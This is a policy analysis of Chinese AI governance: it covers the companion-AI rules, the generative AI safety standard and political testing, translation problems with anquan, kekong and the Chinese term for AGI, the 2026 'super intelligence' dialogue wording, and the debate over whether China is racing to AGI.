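The draft applied to AI that simulates a human personality and interacts emotionally with people in mainland China. The final rules apply only if the emotional interaction is continuous. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, unless the service also offers continuous emotional interaction. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the draft as covering all humanlike AI. This overstates the change, because the draft already required emotional interaction. Companies mainly gained certainty. For example, the maker of a homework tutor that encourages students no longer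 has to wonder whether that encouragement brings the tutor under the rules.

The draft's most demanding clause required a human to take over the conversation if a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, and required the company to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The final rules still require the company to intervene, for example by offering help, and to contact the same people, but a human no longer has to take over. Companies running large apps therefore don't have to keep trained staff available at all hours. Other parts of the clause became broader, and the company must now also contact someone when it finds that a user is suffering a serious financial loss. The draft required emergency contacts only for minors and the elderly, but the final rules require companies to collect a guardian's or emergency contact's details from users generally.

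Under existing standards, a company could train on users' conversations by default, as long as users could turn this off within four clicks. The draft would have required *separate consent* before a company trained on any interaction data. Chen He, a data compliance manager whose commentary Jeffrey Ding translated in ChinAI, expected AI companies to object collectively, and asked whether readers would agree if the app showed them the request as soon as they opened it. The final rules require separate consent only for interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information. In Chinese law that includes information about health, religious belief, financial accounts and anything about a child under 14. People are likely to discuss all of these with an AI companion, so companies have to filter out such material or ask for consent, but they can still train on other conversations by default.

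Ding made a prediction of his own about "core socialist values", the party's official list of twelve values, which includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The draft told companies to use training data that conformed to these values and reflected "excellent traditional Chinese culture". Ding expected the requirement to get weaker, because regulators would struggle to enforce such close scrutiny of training data. (Ding cited Article 6, which only encouraged companies to build applications in line with the values. The duty was in Article 10.)

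The prediction was mostly wrong. The CAC dropped the words about traditional culture, but the final Article 11 still requires training data to meet the demands of core socialist values. The new Article 8 also prohibits companies from generating content that violates those values, which the draft did not do in those words. Ding may still prove right about enforcement, since officials could do little to check whether companies comply.

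The American law firm Baker Botts made a different mistake about the same values, telling readers that the draft required all AI-generated content to conform to them. The draft contained no such clause, but the 2023 measures already required public chatbots to uphold the values, so Baker Botts was roughly right about what companies had to do. The final rules are closer to those existing obligations than the draft was.

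Some of the final rules are stricter than the draft. The draft would have let companies offer emotional companionship to minors with a guardian's consent. The final rules ban virtual relatives, virtual partners and similar relationships for everyone under 18, and require parental consent for other companion services for children under 14. The CAC also added fines, which were not in the draft. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts them at about 1,500 to 15,000 dollars for serious violations, or up to 30,000 dollars if someone's life or health has suffered. But the final rules dropped the draft's ban on services that imitate an elderly person's relatives.

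An investment analyst who valued a Chinese companion app in January 2026 using the draft rules would have overstated its costs by forecasting a large team of human responders and a sharp fall in usable training data. The analyst would also have counted revenue from teenagers that became illegal in July, and ruled out a product for lonely grandparents that the final rules allow. An analyst who remembered 2023 and assumed that final rules are always softer than drafts would have missed the ban for minors and the fines.

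In both cases, regulators gave up requirements that would have been costly to build into a product, such as guaranteed accuracy or human takeover, and kept the political requirements. Two regulations are a small sample, but this pattern is a better guide to the next draft than assuming it will survive unchanged or be weakened in every respect.

### Plans, proposals and voluntary standards

Foreign readers make a similar error with announced plans when they treat an intention as a timetable. After the State Council put an AI law on its agenda in 2023, Sheehan expected China to issue a comprehensive one in the years ahead, and Sun and Zeng thought a model law by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences was probably its precursor. Neither source said the law already existed. Three and a half years later, China has three competing drafts by scholars but no such statute.

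Concordia AI's newsletter described the newest of the three drafts, which legal scholars at Nanjing University released on 9 April 2026. The draft is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the other two, and would leave most details to later regulations. It lists prohibited uses of AI, such as manipulating minors, and high-risk uses in areas such as courts, schools and hospitals. That month, state media published two articles arguing against a unified law, one on the grounds that conditions were "not ripe".

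Technical standards cause the opposite error, because they look optional. In October 2023 TC260 published a draft of the document that companies test their chatbots against, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*. Ding recorded that TC260 later dropped the draft's requirement that companies keep a blacklist of data sources. But the final version of February 2024 was also stricter in places. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* found that it tightened the requirements on the legality of data sources.

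The document became a national standard in April 2025 and took effect that November. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation with a short commentary, notes that the final standard is much more detailed than an earlier draft on matters such as keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. The standard is formally only "recommended", but the February 2024 version, translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, already told companies filing a chatbot to submit an assessment that followed the method in the document. An analyst who counts only legally binding documents would therefore miss the most detailed requirements for Chinese chatbots.

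### What political-content testing requires and costs

The standard sorts the risks of generative AI into 31 types. Eight fall under core socialist values, ranging from inciting people to overthrow the state to pornography. The rest include discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, and violations of other people's rights. "Political-content testing" is therefore a slightly misleading name, though the regulator cares most about the political content. CSET describes the standard's main purpose as preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, including both hate speech and criticism of one-party rule.

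Before the model is tested on the questions with the 90 percent pass mark, the company has to check its sources of training data. It should not use a source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful by the standard's definition. By then it also needs a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords, according to a summary by the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions.

These steps took staff time and computing power, but delay was probably the greater burden at first. Sheehan (2026) recalls in a June essay, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, that some companies waited several months for a decision, while others looked at the requirements and moved from generative AI to industrial applications. The companies that moved are easy to overlook when people judge the burden of the rules, because they never built the chatbots they might have.

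Enforcement has been uneven. Eleven companies had approval within weeks of the measures taking effect in 2023, while others were still waiting months later. Sheehan attributes part of the early delay to officials' inexperience. They had only a crude understanding of the technology when they first met companies to discuss their algorithms in 2022, but years of meetings have since made enforcement faster and more reasonable. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models often.

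Some clauses are also harder to check than others. An official can ask a chatbot about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and see its answer in seconds, but cannot read the trillions of words it was trained on. Regulators are therefore likely to enforce the rules on output much more strictly than those on training data, even though both are worded equally firmly. The 2026 rules for companion apps require app stores to do some of the checking, by confirming that an app has completed its safety assessment and filing before they list it.

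### Whether censorship cripples Chinese models

Some Western commentators have argued that a model trained to avoid so many subjects cannot compete with an American one. The mechanism is plausible, since filtering removes some useful text along with the forbidden text, and a model trained to refuse often may refuse too much. The Chinese authorities anticipated the second problem and limited how often a model may refuse harmless questions. A chatbot that avoided every mention of politics would exceed that limit. The October 2023 draft also asked developers to use more foreign-language training data, which suggests that the regulator was not trying to isolate models from the rest of the world.

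The performance of Chinese models also counts against the claim. When the measures took effect in 2023, the best Chinese models were well behind their American rivals. Sheehan recounts that by early 2025, Chinese companies had models that could compete with American ones on capability and were more efficient. DeepSeek's success had by then wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off American technology stocks.

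In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Perplexity reported that the new version did about as well as the original on tests of mathematics and reasoning. This suggests that developers can add or remove political restrictions late in training without much effect on other abilities. The experiment cannot show whether R1 would have been stronger if DeepSeek had never had to filter its data.

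Censorship makes a model worse at some jobs. A historian of modern China, a journalist or a foreign ministry has good reason to avoid one that evades questions about Taiwan or Xinjiang. But a programmer fixing a bug or an engineer designing a pump would rarely encounter the restrictions, and most commercial uses are more like these. The MERICS commentary on the 2023 measures cited an earlier case of the same error. In 2000 Bill Clinton compared controlling China's internet to nailing "Jello to the wall", but Chinese companies then built a huge digital economy while helping the government censor the internet.

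### Whether regulating at home hands China the lead

The opposite claim is that China barely regulates AI, so every rule an American or European government adopts gives Chinese companies an advantage. Opponents of California's SB 1047 used a version of this argument in 2024. Under the bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. Critics warned that the bill would drive developers out of California and help China catch up. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting chiefly that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

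The analyst who writes as Bit Wise answered the critics with the title of a report on China's chatbot rules, "SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics". The title's point is fair, because SB 1047 never required anything like the CAC's acceptance before release. The Chinese rules also apply to small companies, not just the richest ones. Bit Wise's later explainer, *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, describes how an engineer gets a chatbot through the CAC's process.

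But SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or attack critical infrastructure, while the Chinese tests deal mainly with what a chatbot tells its users. A company could satisfy one without satisfying the other, so China's experience disproves the claim that its companies work without rules but is little evidence of what SB 1047 would have cost.

President Trump made this argument in May 2026, when he cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". On 2 June he signed a slightly weaker version. It set up a voluntary programme in which the government tests powerful new models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in the earlier version.

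Sheehan's essay, published the next day, argues that regulation and competitiveness are compatible, since China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI rules for four years and largely caught up with the United States in that time. Sheehan gives most of the credit to China's engineers and large technology companies, but thinks the way China regulates also helped. Officials issued narrow rules quickly, reused tools such as the algorithm registry, and left many details to standards that companies helped write. Sheehan says that regulation did not cause the catch-up, and that American companies have since regained some of their advantage through better access to capital and computing power.

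This one counterexample disproves the strongest form of the claim, that a country with heavy AI rules cannot compete. It does not show that the rules did China little harm, because nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done without them. They might have caught up a year earlier, or with more companies still competing. Sheehan's own account of firms waiting for months and abandoning generative AI suggests that the rules did some harm, though not how much.

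Two parts of the essay are in tension. If China's rules are the most burdensome in the world, its progress in AI is strong evidence that companies can cope with regulation. That evidence is weaker if regulators have applied the rules flexibly and companies talked them out of the most expensive clauses in 2023, because the burden was then lighter than the texts suggest. The uneven enforcement gives some support to this second reading, but not to the claim that China barely regulates AI, since even a flexible regulator can keep a chatbot off the market for months.

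The American argument also depends on a separate claim, that rules in the United States would slow American companies enough for them to lose their lead. Evidence from China can't settle this. A voluntary test 30 days before release would probably slow a large American lab very little, but a badly designed licensing system could slow it a lot, whatever Beijing does.

Release dates may provide better evidence on the Chinese side. Companies that release the same model at home and abroad need the CAC's acceptance only for the service in mainland China. If the two markets differ little in other ways, the gap between the release dates would roughly measure the delay. It would still miss companies that gave up before they had anything to release.

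## Chinese terms that change meaning in translation

The standard that Chinese companies test their chatbots against has two English titles, *Basic Security Requirements* and *Basic Safety Requirements*. Both are correct, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both meanings. "Safety" will probably make readers think of engineers preventing accidents, and "security" of hackers, spies or the police. The standard also includes tests for political content, which readers would not expect from either title.

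Translators of Chinese AI policy often have to choose between two English words for one Chinese term, and readers then draw conclusions from that choice. *Anquan* (安全), which can mean "safety" or "security", causes the most trouble. *Kekong* (可控, "controllable") and *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能, "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI") also appear in sentences that foreigners often quote.

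### Anquan (安全): safety or security

*Anquan* (安全) means freedom from danger, whatever the danger is. Context usually shows whether to translate it as "safety" or "security," as in 食品安全 (food safety) and 国家安全 (national security). But 人工智能安全 (AI *anquan*) has no settled translation. It may refer to preventing AI from harming people, protecting AI systems from attackers, or protecting the state from what people do with AI.

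In its July 2024 decision on reform, the party's Central Committee told officials to 建立人工智能安全监管制度. The word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security". The official English version has "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", but "an AI security supervision system" would be just as accurate. The official wording resembles the commitments that Western governments made when they set up AI safety institutes, while the alternative suggests more work for the censors and the police.

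The surrounding text supports both readings. The clause appears in a paragraph on public safety that also covers food, medicines and industrial accidents, but the first half of its sentence is about strengthening cybersecurity. An analyst can fairly report that party leaders ordered some kind of AI supervision, but cannot tell from this sentence which dangers they had in mind.

Documents that list the dangers they cover are easier to interpret. If a standard includes tests for leaked personal data and banned political statements, those tests are better evidence of its purpose than its title. The issuing body is weaker evidence, since TC260 began with cybersecurity and now uses the same word, *anquan* ("safety" or "security"), for many other subjects.

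The problem also occurs when English is translated into Chinese. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to show that it would concentrate on crime and national security. The usual Chinese translations of the two names are identical.

### Kekong (可控): controllable by whom

*Kekong* means "controllable" but does not specify who has control. In some documents it means that people can control an AI system, and in others that China controls the technology, so that no foreign government can cut off the supply.

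Xi used both senses at the Politburo's session on AI in April 2025. According to the official account, he called for laws, risk warnings and emergency plans to 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 ("ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable"). He also called for a system of AI hardware and software that is 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), straight after a passage on high-end chips. The word 自主 (*zizhu*, independent) before *kekong* is the best clue that the subject is supply chains. An analyst who missed it could mistake a remark about replacing American chips for a statement about loss of control. An analyst could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss the sentence about risk warnings as industrial policy.

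The phrase 安全可控, usually translated as "secure and controllable", combines two ambiguous words, *anquan* and *kekong*. In 2014 China's banking regulator told banks that 75 percent of their information technology should be 安全可控 by 2019. The regulator defined the phrase partly in terms of supply-chain risk, but American technology companies feared that in practice it meant "Chinese". After foreign protests, the regulator suspended its detailed rules in April 2015.

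In 2019 an expert committee under the science ministry made 安全可控 one of its principles for governing AI. The accompanying explanation called for robust AI systems that people can audit, supervise and trace, so here the phrase referred to how the systems behave. The definition or explanation settles the meaning in both cases, but the meaning remains unclear when a speech or plan only lists 安全可控 among its goals.

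Xi was clearer in Washington on 24 September 2026, when, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language service, he told Trump that they should 保持人类对人工智能技术的管控, "maintain human control over AI technology". Here the controllers are explicitly human, which rules out the supply-chain reading. But the phrase doesn't specify which humans, so a government that tightly controls its companies' models could say it meets the standard.

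### 通用人工智能: AGI or general-purpose AI

通用 means "general" or "general-purpose", and 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence". Together they form 通用人工智能, the normal Chinese term for AGI. Chinese translators of the EU's AI Act also commonly use it for "general-purpose AI", the Act's name for models that can do many tasks, including those behind today's chatbots.

In April 2023, a Politburo meeting on the economy concluded that China should "attach importance to the development of" 通用人工智能 (重视通用人工智能发展), a term that can be translated as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The first translation makes China's leaders appear to have made human-level machines a national priority, while the second suggests that they had noticed ChatGPT, released five months earlier, and wanted China to have something similar. The rest of the published sentence mentions innovation and guarding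 against risks, which fits either reading.

A document that Beijing's city government issued the following month is more helpful. One of its headings refers to 大模型等通用人工智能技术, "large models and other 通用人工智能 technologies". Large models existed in 2023 but AGI did not, so "general-purpose AI" is the more natural translation. A comparison with human abilities would suggest "AGI" instead. The city's usage is only indirect evidence of what the Politburo meant, and judging whether China's leaders are seeking AGI requires much more evidence than this one sentence.

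Many Chinese speakers use the English abbreviation "AGI", but this does not always make their meaning clearer. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* examines a collaborative website called "Way to AGI", which had attracted over two million unique visitors. Its hundreds of documents covered topics such as choosing graphics chips and selling chatbots, and only two articles, both by the same author, dealt with AGI as a concept. A bar in Shanghai had also taken the name. Qian concludes that "AGI" is a business buzzword in this setting. This is good evidence about how hobbyists and the people selling them courses use the term, but it tells us little about what DeepSeek's founder or a minister means by it.

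### A statistical comparison of policy texts

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (January 2026), Guo and Zhang tried to measure how differently governments use AI safety vocabulary. They examined official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but did not report the total number of documents.

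Software divided the texts into terms and kept phrases such as "conformity assessment" together. For the Chinese texts, Guo and Zhang added a dictionary of more than 200 policy terms. A window 15 terms long then moved through each set of texts, and two terms counted as connected if they often appeared in the same window. The strength of the connection between terms *x* and *y* is their normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

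NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂[P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*))] ÷ −log₂ P(*x*, *y*)

P(*x*) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and P(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they only appear together. For example, 128 of the 135 Chinese windows that contain 稳定 (stability) also contain *anquan*. The published counts imply that *anquan* appears in a little over a third of all Chinese windows, so the overlap is far greater than chance, and the score is 0.242.

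The closest neighbour of *anquan* was "stability", followed by "testing" and "rights and interests". The closest neighbour of "safety" was "health" in the European texts, at 0.517, and "robustness" in the American ones, at 0.383. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that cooperation can fail even when everyone is sincere, because governments that use the same words are regulating different things.

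They acknowledge that policy texts may differ from enforcement, that they left out smaller powers, and that three years is a short period. Their tables show more serious problems. The word "safety" occurs only 26 times in the American texts, against 154 times in the European ones and 196 for *anquan*. "Robustness" appears in 15 American windows, the number a single mention would produce as a 15-term window slides past it. The main American finding therefore seems to rest on one mention. The Chinese link with "stability" has more support, but about nine mentions would be enough to produce it.

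Guo and Zhang also describe *anquan* as a unique bridge between technical and political terms. The usual measure of bridging is betweenness, the share of the shortest paths between other terms that run through a given term. *Anquan* scores 0.051, well below "algorithm" (0.286) and "research and development" (0.298).

The study is weakest on whether Chinese governance separates safety from security. The software counted "safety" and "security" separately in English, but in Chinese it could count only *anquan*, which covers both. Guo and Zhang report that Chinese governance fuses the two ideas, but their method would have produced the same result even if every official kept them strictly apart. The counts do show that Chinese policy texts often discuss *anquan* alongside social stability, testing and filing, which fits what companies have to do before releasing a chatbot. They do not support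 the claim that *anquan* is "operationally synonymous" with keeping social order.

### Whether the ambiguity helps

People who want the United States and China to cooperate on AI disagree about whether this ambiguity is useful. According to an article by the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, Sheehan argues that the meaning of "AI anquan" in Chinese policy documents has begun to include international concerns, especially existential risk. An ambiguous word makes such a change easier. An official who wants to discuss runaway AI with foreigners does not need the leadership to approve a new topic, because *anquan* is already policy.

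The China Media Project thinks the ambiguity mostly misleads foreigners, who see their own concerns in the word. Its main example is a pledge that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. In the English version, the companies promised tests to guarantee "AI safety and security". Singer, Sheehan's colleague at Carnegie, took the pledge as a sign of "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks.

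But ten of the 17 companies had also contributed to the CAC's testing standard. A set of sample questions sold as a supplement to that standard treats human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. The China Media Project also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models recommended none and praised the government's efforts. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some programmes but added government-sponsored ones.

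This is strong evidence of what companies must do to open a public chatbot in China, but weaker evidence of what they meant by the pledge, because a company can run political tests for the CAC and separate tests for dangerous abilities on its own initiative. The China Media Project accepts that companies have their own internal benchmarks. Sheehan's claim is about how the word is changing, so a standard that companies began drafting by early 2024 can't refute it.

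Ambiguity probably helps get officials to a meeting but does harm once they start drafting commitments. Suppose the two governments agreed to exchange the results of their "AI anquan tests". China could send results on politically sensitive questions, the United States could send results on biological weapons, and both would have kept the agreement. Negotiators can avoid this by specifying in both languages which danger they want to test for.

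### Machine and unofficial translations

Browser translation renders *anquan* as "safety" or "security" without indicating that there was an alternative. It may also switch between the two within one document, so that a single Chinese term looks like two separate policies. Current language models can list the alternatives and explain them well, but only a reader who already suspects a problem will ask. Better software won't solve this, because no translator can recover a distinction that isn't in the Chinese text. Anyone who quotes a disputed passage should therefore print the Chinese characters beside the English.

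Context sometimes makes a disputed translation less important. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned of a 智能爆发. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) translates this as "intelligence explosion", the usual term for AI rapidly improving itself, but notes that some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "intelligence burst". Whichever translation is right, the journal went on to warn that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

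### The "super intelligence" announcement

In September 2026 President Trump was trying to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Late on 25 September, after Xi's state visit, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announcing that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. Within hours Xinhua published China's list of results, first in Chinese and then in English as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

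| | White House | Xinhua, Chinese | Xinhua, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | 中美人工智能对话 | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | 今年11月 (this November) | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For 人工智能事件 (AI incidents) | For "AI incidents" |
| New term for AI | Both leaders agreed to use it | No mention | No mention |

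When a reporter asked about the American wording on 26 September, the foreign ministry replied, 中方重视美方的立场，也尊重美方的提法 ("China attaches importance to the US position and respects the US formulation"). The ministry chose 尊重 (respect), although the list of results repeatedly uses 同意 (agree) for what the two sides had settled. It also attributed the 提法, or way of putting something, to the American side alone. The answer ends by inviting all parties to 寻求共识 ("seek consensus"), which suggests that Trump and Xi had not already reached one.

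Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) keeps this caution in English. An unofficial version, ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), quotes the answer accurately but also paraphrases the spokesperson as saying that international partners "should adjust to emerging realities". The Chinese text uses 可以 ("can"), not "should", and doesn't mention adjusting. Someone who read only the paraphrase could conclude that Beijing was urging other countries to adopt Trump's term.

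*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) attributed the claim of agreement on the term to the White House, but some reporters dropped that attribution. Two days after the foreign ministry's answer, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) stated as fact that both leaders had agreed to the term. Xi may have said something polite in private that the Americans took for agreement, and the ministry did not deny it. But the public record shows only that Washington announced an agreement on the term and Beijing avoided confirming it, which is not enough evidence to report that China has adopted the term.

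The opposite problem had arisen in May, when both governments described their relationship as one of "strategic stability". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compared the governments' own summaries of the meeting and found that the two sides meant different things by the term. In September, they used different words for what were apparently the same talks and communication channel.

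The choice of term could still affect what the channel covers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the word for AI that far surpasses human abilities, although ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) credits Trump with coining "super intelligence". The Chinese equivalent, 超级智能, can have the same meaning. With that meaning, a channel for "SI incidents" would exclude an accident involving today's AI agents, while the Chinese text would include it. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Trump's order of 29 September gave federal regulators 60 days to define the term, so Washington had announced the channel before it had an official definition of "super intelligence".

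## The claim that China is racing to artificial general intelligence

The term "super intelligence" fit the race narrative that many people in Washington already believed, in which the United States and China are competing to build AGI first and the winner gains lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the belief behind this narrative the "dominance doctrine". The doctrine holds that once AI can do AI research, the leading country will improve its systems faster than anyone else, so its lead will keep growing. On this view, the country can then use its lead to develop new weapons, and perhaps to disable a rival's nuclear forces with little loss to itself.

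Whether China is racing to AGI depends on what its leaders want, what its AI companies want, and what either of them can do. A founder can hope to build AGI while ministers plan for better factories. A country can also build excellent models without expecting any of them to give it a decisive lead.

"Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, did much to popularise the idea of a race. Amadori and colleagues quote a passage from it saying that things could change "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI". Aschenbrenner was predicting that China would join the race, but many people who repeat the argument say that it already has.

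### What the three plans contain

Most of the argument about China's leaders concerns three national documents. The oldest, the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, sets targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and AGI is not among them. The goal for 2030, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), is for China to become the world's "primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

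The plan's list of research topics is more ambitious. It includes combining human and machine intelligence so that learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The Chinese term for AGI, which can also mean "general-purpose AI", appears in a box on basic theories, where the translators rendered it as "common AI". So the plan did include ideas close to AGI, as a few topics among dozens that also included quantum computing and virtual reality.

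The State Council (2025) opinions on the "AI+" initiative never use the term AGI. Their main targets are for more than 70 percent of the economy and society to use smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Most of the text is about applying AI in areas such as farming, schools, shops and elder care. A short passage on models supports research along several technical paths, and another calls for breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Such clusters would help someone build AGI, but they would also help a company run chatbots for hundreds of millions of people.

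The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, has a single clause on artificial general intelligence: 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Euclera translates this as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", although the Chinese has no word for "actively". A forum post about the clause was headlined *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, although according to the same post, the clause takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

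Informed readers disagree about what the clause means. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), notes that the plan's next sentence deals separately with general-purpose large models, and concludes that the clause must refer to AGI. Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), reads it as "general-purpose AI". Qian has the better argument about the wording, since the drafters had another term for today's models. Costigan is more helpful on how much the clause matters. The government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, did not mention AGI.

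Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That is true only if the Chinese term for AGI meant something weaker when it was used in 2017.

China is still plainly competing hard in AI as a whole, but whether its leaders are racing to reach AGI in particular is disputed. Martin Chorzempa, another contributor to the forum, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with six in the previous one. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan promises "extraordinary measures" to support AI and other technologies.

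### The case that AGI is a state aim

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, makes the fullest case that China is racing to AGI. It begins with the 2017 plan and a 2018 speech in which Xi urged scientists to enter AI's uncharted territory. Local governments then set up programmes with AGI in their names, and Johnson argues that AGI had become an explicit national goal by 2025.

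Local government programmes are the strongest evidence for the claim. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Anhui province had a three-year action plan for AGI by 2023, and in April 2025 Shanghai started an AGI programme that covered brain-inspired AI and *embodied* AI, which learns by acting through a robot or other physical machine.

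Johnson also answers the usual objection that Chinese plans are mostly about applications. Johnson argues that applications bring money and political legitimacy, while frontier research gives China control over the technology, so the two support each other. If this is right, a plan that focuses on applications such as smart tractors and care homes is not evidence against an interest in AGI.

The article's readings of the national documents are weaker. Johnson writes that the AI+ opinions urge firms to build their operations on "general intelligence", but CSET's translation of the sentence has only "AI". An industry ministry meeting in June 2025 discussed "general large models", meaning models like those behind chatbots, and Johnson treats this as a decision about AGI. The article also emphasizes the phrase "strong generalization capabilities" in the 2017 plan, which is an ordinary machine-learning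 term for working well on new data. Johnson also says that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the Chinese term for AGI, after quoting that term from the 2017 plan.

Without these readings, Johnson has good evidence of local programmes but little evidence of a national AGI goal before 2026. Chinese cities compete for money and attention, so a programme's name may reflect what a mayor thinks will attract funding more than what Xi wants.

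*Wuhan's AI Development*, a CSET report (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), argues that American analysts are looking for the wrong kind of project. American labs mostly train ever larger language models. Some Chinese state institutes think that AI needs to learn by interacting with an environment, and they are testing this idea in Wuhan. A Peking University group there is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people that draws on data about real ones. Officials could use it to try out policies or monitor the movement of crowds. Its developers also hope that the AI will become more general as it learns from this activity.

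Analysts assessing risk usually judge how serious China is about AGI by the size of its computing clusters. If AGI could come from a simulator or from robots, analysts using that measure would miss the effort altogether.

However, much of the evidence that Wuhan's projects lead towards AGI comes from the people building them, who have an incentive to make big promises. Crowd monitoring and factory software are worth paying for even if AGI never emerges. Hannas and colleagues also state that China's national government shares DeepSeek's goal of building AGI, citing DeepSeek's own profile and an earlier CSET paper on research institutions. Their report has better evidence in the 2025 AGI funding guide of the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main state funder of basic research. The guide shows that the state pays for AGI research, but it is weak evidence of how urgent the leaders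 think that research is.

### The case that Beijing mainly wants economic growth

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close, and that its top leaders had not made it a national priority. They saw no sign of a huge state investment like the Manhattan Project. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026) describes Chinese companies as competing to make AI cheaper to run, more widely used and better integrated into cars, phones and robots. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* interprets the Five-Year Plan as putting broad use ahead of frontier research alone.

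ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, presented the argument in early 2025 as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Believer pointed to the Politburo's use of the term AGI in April 2023. The Skeptic replied that *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, had soon defined AGI as AI that can do several kinds of task and had described it as still at an early stage. The industry ministry then made AGI one focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The AGI projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of around 100,000.

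The Believer's best evidence was a February 2025 article in *People's Daily* by Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, which said the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI". ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case on government policy, but warned that this could change quickly.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, a step the article considers necessary for any serious state AGI project. However, the Five-Year Plan does call for monitoring and scheduling computing power nationwide. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina's forum that the planned network would pool computing resources and send work to underused data centres.

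That kind of pooling serves many users with modest needs, but training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, which is hard to do between distant cities. It is therefore more accurate to say that Beijing is pooling computing power to reduce waste but has not concentrated it in a single AGI project. This could change, since the plan also orders feasibility studies for ultra-large computing clusters.

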